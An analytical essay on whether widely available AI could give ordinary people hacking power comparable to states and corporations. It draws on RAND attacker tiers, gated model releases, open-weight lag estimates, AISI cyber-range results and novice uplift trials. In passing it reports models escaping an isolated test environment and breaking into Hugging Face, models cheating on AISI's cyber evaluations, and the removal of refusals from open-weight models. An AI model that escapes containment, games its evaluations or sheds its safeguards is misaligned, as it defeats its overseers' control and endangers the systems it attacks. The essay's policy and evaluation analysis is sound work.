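# Would wide access to powerful AI let ordinary people match elites in capability and in the threats they pose?

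## The argument and its terms

Democratising AI usually means making AI systems widely available to people outside the organisations that build them. Some supporters expect this to have political as well as economic results. They argue that if everyone has powerful AI tools, ordinary people will be able to check elites. They often have hacking tools in mind, because a program costs almost nothing to copy and can reach the computers of a ministry or a bank from anywhere. In this debate, ordinary people are individuals and small groups without institutional budgets, specialist staff or privileged access to AI models. Elites are states, large companies, AI developers and very rich individuals, who can buy staff, computing power and early access. The supporters hope for counterpower, the ability of ordinary people to make elites change course by harming their interests or by acting without them.

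*On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), distinguishes three meanings of "democratise": giving many people access to AI, putting a single AI under a democratic government, and letting people vote on a single AI's actions. Only wide access gives individuals AI that they control themselves.

### The claim and two replies

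When ChatGPT first appeared, it looked as if only a big company could run large language models, the systems behind such chatbots. Stanley (2025) points out in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* that developers have since made small models increasingly capable, and that people can now run useful versions on their own hardware. The ACLU, the American civil-liberties organisation where Stanley works, asks whom AI will empower, alluding to George Orwell's contrast between the tank and the musket.

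People discussing AI at home online express the hope most plainly. One participant wanted ordinary people to master the technology, and thought that enough households with their own AI could overcome the influence of corporations. The participant gave the example of a town whose residents photograph their shopping receipts so that the town's own AI can compare what they paid. In another discussion, a sceptic objected that whatever makes small models more efficient also makes large ones more efficient, and that some harder problem will always need more computing power and memory. Someone replied that "good enough" covers nearly everything people want, just as a home computer renders a video game beautifully and only a film studio needs the machines that render a film.

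Both of them may be right about video games, but a household rendering a game is not competing with the studio. When two sides have opposing goals, as an attacker and a defender do, how far one is ahead of the other matters a great deal.

A harsher version of the argument comes from a commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay about who should hold dangerous AI. The commenter argues that the masses became politically relevant when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. This "threat-value" protected them in a way their economic value never had, since a slave in a diamond mine is valuable too. The commenter wants weapons that are cheap and hard to defend against so that the masses keep their threat-value. Other supporters of wide access worry less about weapons than about who would control AI if most people could not. *All Watched Over*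 (2026), by a writer who works on AI safety, grants that the risks are real, as were the Soviet spies of the McCarthy period and the terrorists of Edward Snowden's day, but judges that those threats did not justify the freedoms lost.

Opponents reply that elites will run larger models, and more of them, than any household can, and that elites will be better protected. The commenter who praises threat-value partly agrees, conceding that drone swarms can stop other drone swarms and that no weapon the commenter can imagine, except one that would kill everyone first, would let a terrorist cell defeat an army. But the commenter thinks a handful of people could still harm the strongest, and that this is enough to make them a threat.

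### Four premises

The argument for counterpower rests on four premises:

1. Ordinary people will have powerful AI tools.
2. Those tools will bring their capability close to that of elites.
3. Elites will be unable to protect what they value.
4. Ordinary people can turn the resulting threat into leverage.

The "build more" reply is an objection to premise 2. Someone who makes it can accept that every household will run a good model and still deny that the gap will close, because the intelligence agency will be running thousands of copies of a better one. The reply also counts against premise 1 if developers keep their strongest models to themselves. The "better protected" reply is an objection to premise 3, and it can succeed even if premise 2 is true, since two equally skilled burglars may both fail to break into the same vault. Neither reply addresses premise 4. A person who is able to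 hurt a bank might still have no way to use that ability to get anything from the bank.

Not every supporter needs all four premises. The commenter's peasants never equalled the knights in wealth or training. The essay the comment was posted under offers a modern case, though its author favours central control of dangerous AI. The United States has overwhelming conventional superiority over North Korea but cannot impose its preferences because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Refuting premise 2 would therefore defeat the hope of matching elites but not the hope of threatening them, which would then depend mostly on premise 3.

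*Against the permanent underclass* challenges that premise from the elites' side. It predicts that returns on capital will spike and that a great unhappy underclass will emerge for a time, but asks how the owners could make their position permanent when they would have to protect property rights, maintain a monopoly on violence and keep the clusters of AI processors running. This is a good question for anyone who takes elite security for granted, but it doesn't establish that the owners would fail, and AI might well make guarding things cheaper.

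*On democratizing ASI* outlines a way to make the premises true by design. Everyone gets a personal AI assistant that is smart but well short of superintelligence. Developers then improve AI by a step small enough that the new generation could not defeat all the old assistants combined. Everyone gets the new version, and the cycle repeats. A leading developer that kept a new generation for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which it would lose. The scheme makes wide access a policy and keeps capabilities roughly equal by limiting the size of each step.

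The essay's author gives the gradual approach perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting around the problem that a developer may refuse to share, and doubts that it helps at all if attacking is easier than defending. It would also need a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down a party that went rogue. These measures would centralize a good deal of power, although the plan aims to spread it. The author would rather pause frontier AI development.

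### Having a tool, doing better, drawing level

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between having a tool, being more capable than before, and being equal to a rival. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni found a related confusion in 2026, when he drew on five books and seven articles to set out the arguments over whether AI helps or harms democracy for GeekWire, a technology news site. He noticed that the pessimists argue about who controls AI, while the optimists argue about who gets to use it. He compares AI to a hydroelectric dam, where a few owners hold the turbines but anybody can plug into the grid. Similarly, anybody can use a leading model for $20 a month, but about half a dozen companies own the models and the data centres that train them.

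Premise 1 is about access in Etzioni's sense, which implies little about control. A subscriber can use the model for as long as the company allows, and on the company's terms.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person's results are with AI than without it. Etzioni gives the example of a large American firm whose customer-support agents became 15% more productive on average when it gave them an AI assistant. The newest and least skilled agents gained most and the most experienced gained little, so the tool narrowed the gap between workers. The result does not measure the gap between the workers and the firm, which had chosen the tool and could withdraw it.

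Parity means being able to do roughly what a rival can do at the same time, so it depends on the rival's uplift as much as on one's own. Elites get uplift too. Etzioni cites research on China in which local unrest led governments to buy facial-recognition AI, and the purchases then suppressed later unrest. Suppose AI lets an amateur examine 40 computer systems a month for flaws, up from 10, and lets an agency examine 4,000, up from 1,000. Both have improved fourfold and the ratio between them is still 100 to 1, but the absolute gap has grown from 990 to 3,960. Someone who can do in 2027 what an agency could do in 2025 has reached parity only if the agency has not improved in the meantime.

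AI can still make ordinary people more of a threat without making them as capable as elites. If a system's defences stop anyone who can do less than 30 units of work, the amateur who has gone from 10 to 40 gets in, however far ahead the agency is. Whether ordinary people can threaten an elite target depends on how good its defences are and how fast they improve, not on how far amateurs trail other attackers.

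### Flaws, patches and models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

A patch protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it. For example, a researcher might discover in January that a stranger can change the settings of the wireless router in a dentist's waiting room without the password. Until the maker learns of the flaw, security specialists call an exploit for it a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to respond. The researcher reports the problem, and in March the maker publishes a patch. But the router doesn't update itself, and nobody at the practice thinks to install the patch. In October the router still has the flaw, and anyone who read the maker's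 announcement knows the flaw exists.

Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. They work best when the model runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's account checks and try to train the refusals out of it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the 2026 dispute over such models, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft and Meta, have backed open weights in a public letter, while the industry expects these models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

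A cyber range is a simulated computer network where researchers can test attack skill without harming real systems. How far a model's success on a range carries over to a live company's network depends on how closely the range resembles that network.

### Five levels of attacker

"Elite" is a vague word for a hacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation, offers a more exact scale. It sorts attacks by the resources behind a single operation, and estimates how likely an operation at each level is to succeed with a given method against an average technology company with only basic security. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and was meant to help AI companies decide which attackers they must defend against.

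| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Who works at this level | Chance of success using a flaw with an uninstalled patch | Chance of finding and using a zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Many hobbyists | 40–60% | Up to 20% |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers | 60–80% | 20–40% |
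| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | Over 80% | Over 80% |
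| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of operations | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Ordinary people mostly sit at levels 1 and 2, and leading states at levels 4 and 5. The budget at level 5 is a million times the budget at level 1. Criminal syndicates and insiders fall in the middle. Insiders can rank there without much money or hacking expertise because, like a disgruntled senior researcher, they already have access to the organisation's secrets. The scale ranks operations rather than wealth, so a billionaire has no place on it unless he employs security staff.

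The two columns of odds differ most for amateurs, who have a fair chance against the company that did not install its patches but a poor chance of finding something new. A syndicate does equally well at both. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five levels to study the theft of AI research ideas. Its experts thought several methods were feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems, mainly because the defenders had made mistakes. This supports premise 3, at least where elites are careless.

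The most capable attackers have some advantages that have little to do with code. Level 4 and 5 operations can count on legal cover and the interception of communications. RAND estimates that the chance of getting their own candidate hired by the target is at most 20% for the three lower levels and above 80% for level 5. An AI model that finds software flaws provides none of these advantages. The budgets probably also understate the states' lead, because a state can reuse tools and infrastructure in its next operation. The top states can each mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year.

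These are expert judgements from 2024, and the experts agreed far more about the three lower levels than about states. Each estimate also covers only one operation. If twenty amateurs each had a 10% chance against a company of this kind, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got in somewhere would be about 88%. Ordinary people have this advantage because there are many of them, but the victim would be whichever company happened to be weak. A threat meant to influence a particular government or billionaire has to reach that target.

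## Who can use the strongest AI tools, and when

The argument for counterpower depends on ordinary people having powerful AI tools. Whether they can use those tools for hacking depends largely on what a model's developer allows. Suppose a freelance web designer suspects a flaw in a client's software and wants an AI model to write an exploit to prove the flaw is real. If the developer offers the model only to selected firms, she can't use it. If the developer sells it to the public with safeguards, the model may help her repair the code but refuse to write the exploit. A security company that the developer has vetted can get the exploit, because the developer has relaxed the safeguards for that customer. If the designer has the model's weights, she can remove the refusals herself.

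In practice these four degrees of access overlap. Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase* describes intermediate tiers at the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Members get models that are slightly less permissive than those with the most restricted access but better at hacking than those on general sale. Vetted users also remain under some supervision.

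### Release by invitation

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* reports that Anthropic kept the model off general sale, citing cybersecurity concerns. Roughly 40 technology firms and institutions received it at first, but most governments and central banks did not, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, a summary of reporting by the magazine Rest of World.

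Mediafax's Romanian news report *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces an online post that lists 13 big American firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview. They include Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and a single bank, JPMorganChase. Chinese firms could not join the programme.

OpenAI followed within weeks with GPT-5.5-Cyber, also for trusted firms only. Both companies favoured businesses they considered critical to the internet, such as the largest cloud providers and cybersecurity firms. They wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar capabilities spread. They assume that this spread will happen, and don't claim to be able to keep such tools from the public for good.

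In July, two OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme so that the company could use OpenAI's latest models to test its own defences, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's next model just went rogue and beat a benchmark* (2026).

Governments can also restrict access. Hindustan Times reports that in June the Trump administration limited the use of Mythos and of Fable 5, a general-access Anthropic model with weaker hacking abilities.

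These choices divide elites from one another as well as from everybody else. A central bank outside the programme had no better access to Mythos Preview than the web designer did, although it could afford far more staff. Wealth helps an organisation get an invitation, but nationality and a relationship with the developer matter too.

### Astra for the public

GPT-6 Astra reached many more people, in a restricted form. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. A model can meet this threshold in either of two ways:

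- It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI said it restricted the model because malicious people could use it for attacks and because it could take harmful, unauthorised actions. It planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, then widen that access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for vetted organisations.

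The release began two days later. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Daybreak participants got the model first and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to frustrated subscribers for a "messy rollout". OpenAI had promised Astra to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* explains that their version can review code for security problems but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw. The web designer would therefore not get what she asked for, even with access to Astra.

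Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmful requests that succeed in practice may well be lower than the remaining 8.5%, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But OpenAI chose the test, and a patient attacker might find tricks that the collection lacks. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

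OpenAI kept the same division for two later models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced a model trained specially to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities. The company offered the model to selected customers of Daybreak Red, another part of the vetted programme, and named Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the firms already using it. Later that month it released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

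The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the institute's hardest simulated network. AISI had disabled the safeguards, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so a subscriber should not expect the same performance. OpenAI similarly pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that anyone who wants broader access to the public model's cyber abilities must pass an extra security review, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* from TRT Haber.

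For ordinary work, the public waits days or weeks for some of the strongest models. For attack work, people outside the vetted programmes must defeat the safeguards or use a model whose weights they can download. Developers get access even earlier than their chosen customers. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was a pre-release system more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest product at the time.

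### What anyone can download

AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far downloadable, or open-weight, models trail the leading ones. It compared each open-weight model with closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that had achieved about the same results. The lag is the number of months between their release dates.

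AISI used 70 narrow tasks covering skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and only eight called for ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

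AISI tested two leading open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The comparison also included Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the 70 tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, about 4 months older | Similar to Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on the simulated network | As far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Less far than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
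| Cost of a 100-million-token network run | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |
| Average cost of a task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI's headline estimate is that open models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On the simulated network, only GLM-5.2 fits that estimate. V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best closed models when Anthropic released it, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must exceed seven months.

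AISI places less weight on the network results because it has few such ranges, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared. Safeguards hardly interfered, since V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and its refusals didn't persist.

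These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the true costs may differ. Even so, an ordinary person could probably afford a model that costs less than $50 for a long attempt to break into a company network.

### After the jump in April

GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched only closed models that came out before Mythos Preview. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its lag figures don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

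An early test came in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leaders. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

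The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The hardest task is gaining the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models did this for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did it for none.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. If a single success is enough, Kimi K3 was about three months behind, but it still couldn't complete the attack most of the time.

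UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An unvetted person who wants to carry out an attack may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

Estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also show open models lagging further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber capability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores where the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch estimates the general lag at only about four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that estimate alongside a figure of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind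 the Firefox browser. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, but its figure agrees with Epoch's.

The difference looked smaller in a November comparison. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models attack two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only to vetted users, achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with the OpenAI model. On the harder network, where the attacker had to use one company's systems to reach another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. Mediafax gives no results for Astra or GPT-6 Cyber, so vetted users might have been able to do better than 81%.

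In both the Vals and AISI tests, the open models fell furthest behind on longer, more complicated attacks. Ordinary people may therefore get help with individual steps of an attack some months before they get a model that can reliably carry out the whole attack.

### Having the weights and running them

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people can run it at home. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI processors. On Mozilla's chart of models by hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one processor scores about 23 points below it. Tom's Hardware notes that both gaps are larger than the one behind the four-month figure, which compares models that users reach over the internet.

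Most people will rent machines instead. Renting is cheap, as AISI's costs show, but the owner of the machines can monitor customers or turn them away, which brings back some of the dependence that open weights are supposed to remove. A customer who is turned away can look for another host, an option she would not have if OpenAI refused her access to Astra. Running a model that nobody else can monitor or switch off requires either expensive hardware or a weaker model.

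### The forecast for 2027

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded to AISI's December test in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Using AISI's figure of a four-to-six-month lag, he concluded that "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities will likely become available in open models during 2027". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes the passage.

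OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. A lag of four to six months puts the date between January and March 2027, and Barry's lag of six to seven months puts it in March or April. "During 2027" therefore allows for considerable delay.

Haigh's forecast needs that room because it assumes that the lag measured before April's jump will continue after it. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 had not done so in July. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six versions of Firefox in a controlled test, at about $1,000 each, by studying patches that had not yet reached users. That is a serious ability for a model that anyone can download, but the test didn't compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. The forecast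 is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that open models made up April's jump within seven months.

### What a few months are worth

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leaders are moving. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every 4.7 months. The longest tasks that a model *m* months behind can complete are then shorter by a factor of 2^(*m*/4.7), which is 1.8 for a four-month lag and 2.8 for a seven-month lag. If the best closed model could complete a ten-hour task, the best open model could complete one of about 3.6 to 5.5 hours.

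The doubling time is now very uncertain because the newest models complete the hardest tests available. TRT Haber reports that AISI's staff had expected to use their newest test for several months, but the models passed it at once. A model that completes every task might also manage much longer ones, but the test can't measure how long. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, open models that lag by four to seven months can handle only tasks 2.5 to 5 times shorter than the leading models can. Open models could therefore fall further behind in what they can do even if the lag in months stayed the same.

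Mozilla's figures for general tasks suggest instead that open models are catching up. It calculates that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would draw level in about eleven months. Two fitted curves are weak grounds for expecting that, but they show how much the estimate depends on which models and tasks it includes.

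Believers in counterpower can argue that the public soon gets access to all the AI capabilities that elites have. So far this has been roughly true of any fixed level of ability, and it matters most when the target doesn't change. If a router in a dentist's waiting room has a flaw that nobody patches, an attacker who has to wait from September to March for a good enough model can still exploit it.

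Sceptics are also right that the public never has the current best model. This matters most when the target's owner has a newer model and has used the waiting time to find and patch flaws. The Hindustan Times article compares the vetted firms to the key workers who received early doses of vaccine in the pandemic. But people who waited for a vaccine eventually got the same protection as the key workers, whereas the vetted firms will be using a newer model by the time the public has the equal of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had already set a new record on Epoch's general index by November.

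Both readings assume that somebody will keep publishing strong models. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 come from three Chinese companies, and any of them could decide to keep its next model private, or the Chinese government could require it to. People could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but without new open models the lag would grow by a month every month. At the illustrative rate of doubling, a year of this would widen the difference in task length almost sixfold.

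## What AI lets an unskilled person do

Suppose the web designer who wanted an exploit has never broken into a computer, but she now has a capable open-weight model and has removed its refusals. Premise 2, that AI brings people like her close to elites in capability, can be true only if the model lets her do more than she could before.

The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks wide access to powerful AI will let ordinary people match elites, because computers have separated skill from ability. He argues in Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that the two were the same for most of history. In 1998 seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but whatever they could really have done depended on what they knew. He contrasts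 them with "script kiddies", who understood neither computers nor security but ran attack tools that other people had written. The number of potential attackers grew as those tools spread, and Schneier expects AI to increase it much faster.

A ready-made tool does only what its author planned, so a script kiddie is stuck when it fails. An AI model can read the error message and try something else. Schneier concedes that AI systems still do better in the hands of skilled attackers. He also claims that small open models are already as good as the leading ones, but AISI and Epoch AI have measured lags that contradict this.

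Schneier worries about what kind of person gains ability without skill. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, yet murderous doctors are rare, which he attributes to a long training that teaches ethics along with medicine. This argument fits hackers less well. RAND's scale of attackers includes a level for crime syndicates with ten experienced professionals, so learning to hack evidently doesn't make people honest. The need for skill probably limited the number of attackers more than ethical training did.

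### Attacks with nobody at the keyboard

If a model can complete an attack by itself, its user needs hardly any skill. AISI tests whether models can do this by giving them a goal on its cyber ranges and no further human input.

Before it built ranges, AISI relied mostly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each exercise tests only one skill, though, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines.

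The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first look at a company's network to control of all of it. AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts in April. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished in six of ten. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on the computers that control industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

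With only ten attempts, the newer version would have led by at least this much on The Last Ones nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because the April version got stuck there in the ordinary office part of the network.

AISI had built The Last Ones with flaws arranged into a route for the attacker. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, had no planted route. AISI and the American security company SpecterOps built it as the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The firm's office, management and research systems were administered separately. A model started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

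The work took five months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. By the time AISI published the results on 1 December, two models had succeeded.

| Range | Model | Runs completed | Median time | Median cost |
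|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

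An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even GPT-6 Astra's median cost is less than half of the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur's operation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may still fail sometimes, since a model with a 78% success rate would get the same result about one time in twenty.

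The models' methods impressed AISI as much as their scores did. Help Net Security quotes AISI's technical report, which describes models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Many script kiddies couldn't do this work themselves, and the tools they use don't do it for them.

### How the ranges differ from a real company

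AISI tested the Astra models without their safeguards, on a network that ran automatic protection software but had no security team to watch for intruders or respond to them. A model was not penalized for setting off alarms on The Last Ones. A noisy attack that would lead a bank's security staff to disconnect machines within an hour could continue for days in this test.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what a model can do once somebody has got in, and getting in may be the harder part for an amateur. AISI plans to test starts from both outside and inside the network in the next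 version.

Other differences are harder to weigh. AISI turned off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly inside a simulation, and the machines lacked any patches issued since September 2026. Those choices helped the attacker. But the network had no employees to trick, no forgotten old servers, and no cloud services, which most organisations use. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the network may have been more secure than those of many real companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies without human help. He also warns that the test offers no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

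AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a person steering the model might improve them. But in July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so scores on such tests may sometimes be too high.

In a separate test, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, had GPT-6 Astra look for zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. So Astra's improvement over Sol was not limited to AISI's network, though it was much smaller here than the jump from no completed runs to all of them there.

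AISI did not measure how much either Astra model could help a human attacker. Doing so takes a trial with people in it.

### Novices with chatbots, then with agents

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that RAND ran at AISI's request between September 2025 and January 2026. In it, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, were given three simulated cyberattacks to carry out from beginning to end. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half could not.

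The AI helped less than one might have expected from its makers' test scores. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. But most of the trial's estimates of how much AI helped were not statistically significant, so chance could account for them.

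AI helped the novices most with the first questions in each attack. It gave them some basic knowledge and enough motivation to carry on, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding." Schachner and Wachter (2026), who followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience through a set of such exercises, describe complicated tools and opaque procedures as a major barrier for beginners. A chatbot is good at explaining what a tool is for, but it can't stop a beginner from misreading the tool's output.

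Safeguards also led the AI to refuse at least one request from half of the people who used it, and 40% of those people had to ask three or more further times. Our web designer, with her altered open-weight model, would not have faced these refusals, so the trial may understate how much AI would help her.

RAND published the trial in May 2026 and superseded it with another study in June. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model run commands on a computer. They used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were on general sale, unlike Mythos Preview. Claude Code solved each challenge in less than an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The human participants had had eight hours and the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. The prompts to Claude Code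 contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze.

The difference probably arises because an agent handles most of the steps where a novice can go wrong. With a chatbot, the novice had to understand the advice, judge whether it was right, type the commands and describe what happened. Claude Code does all of this itself. But RAND used newer models as well as an agent, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

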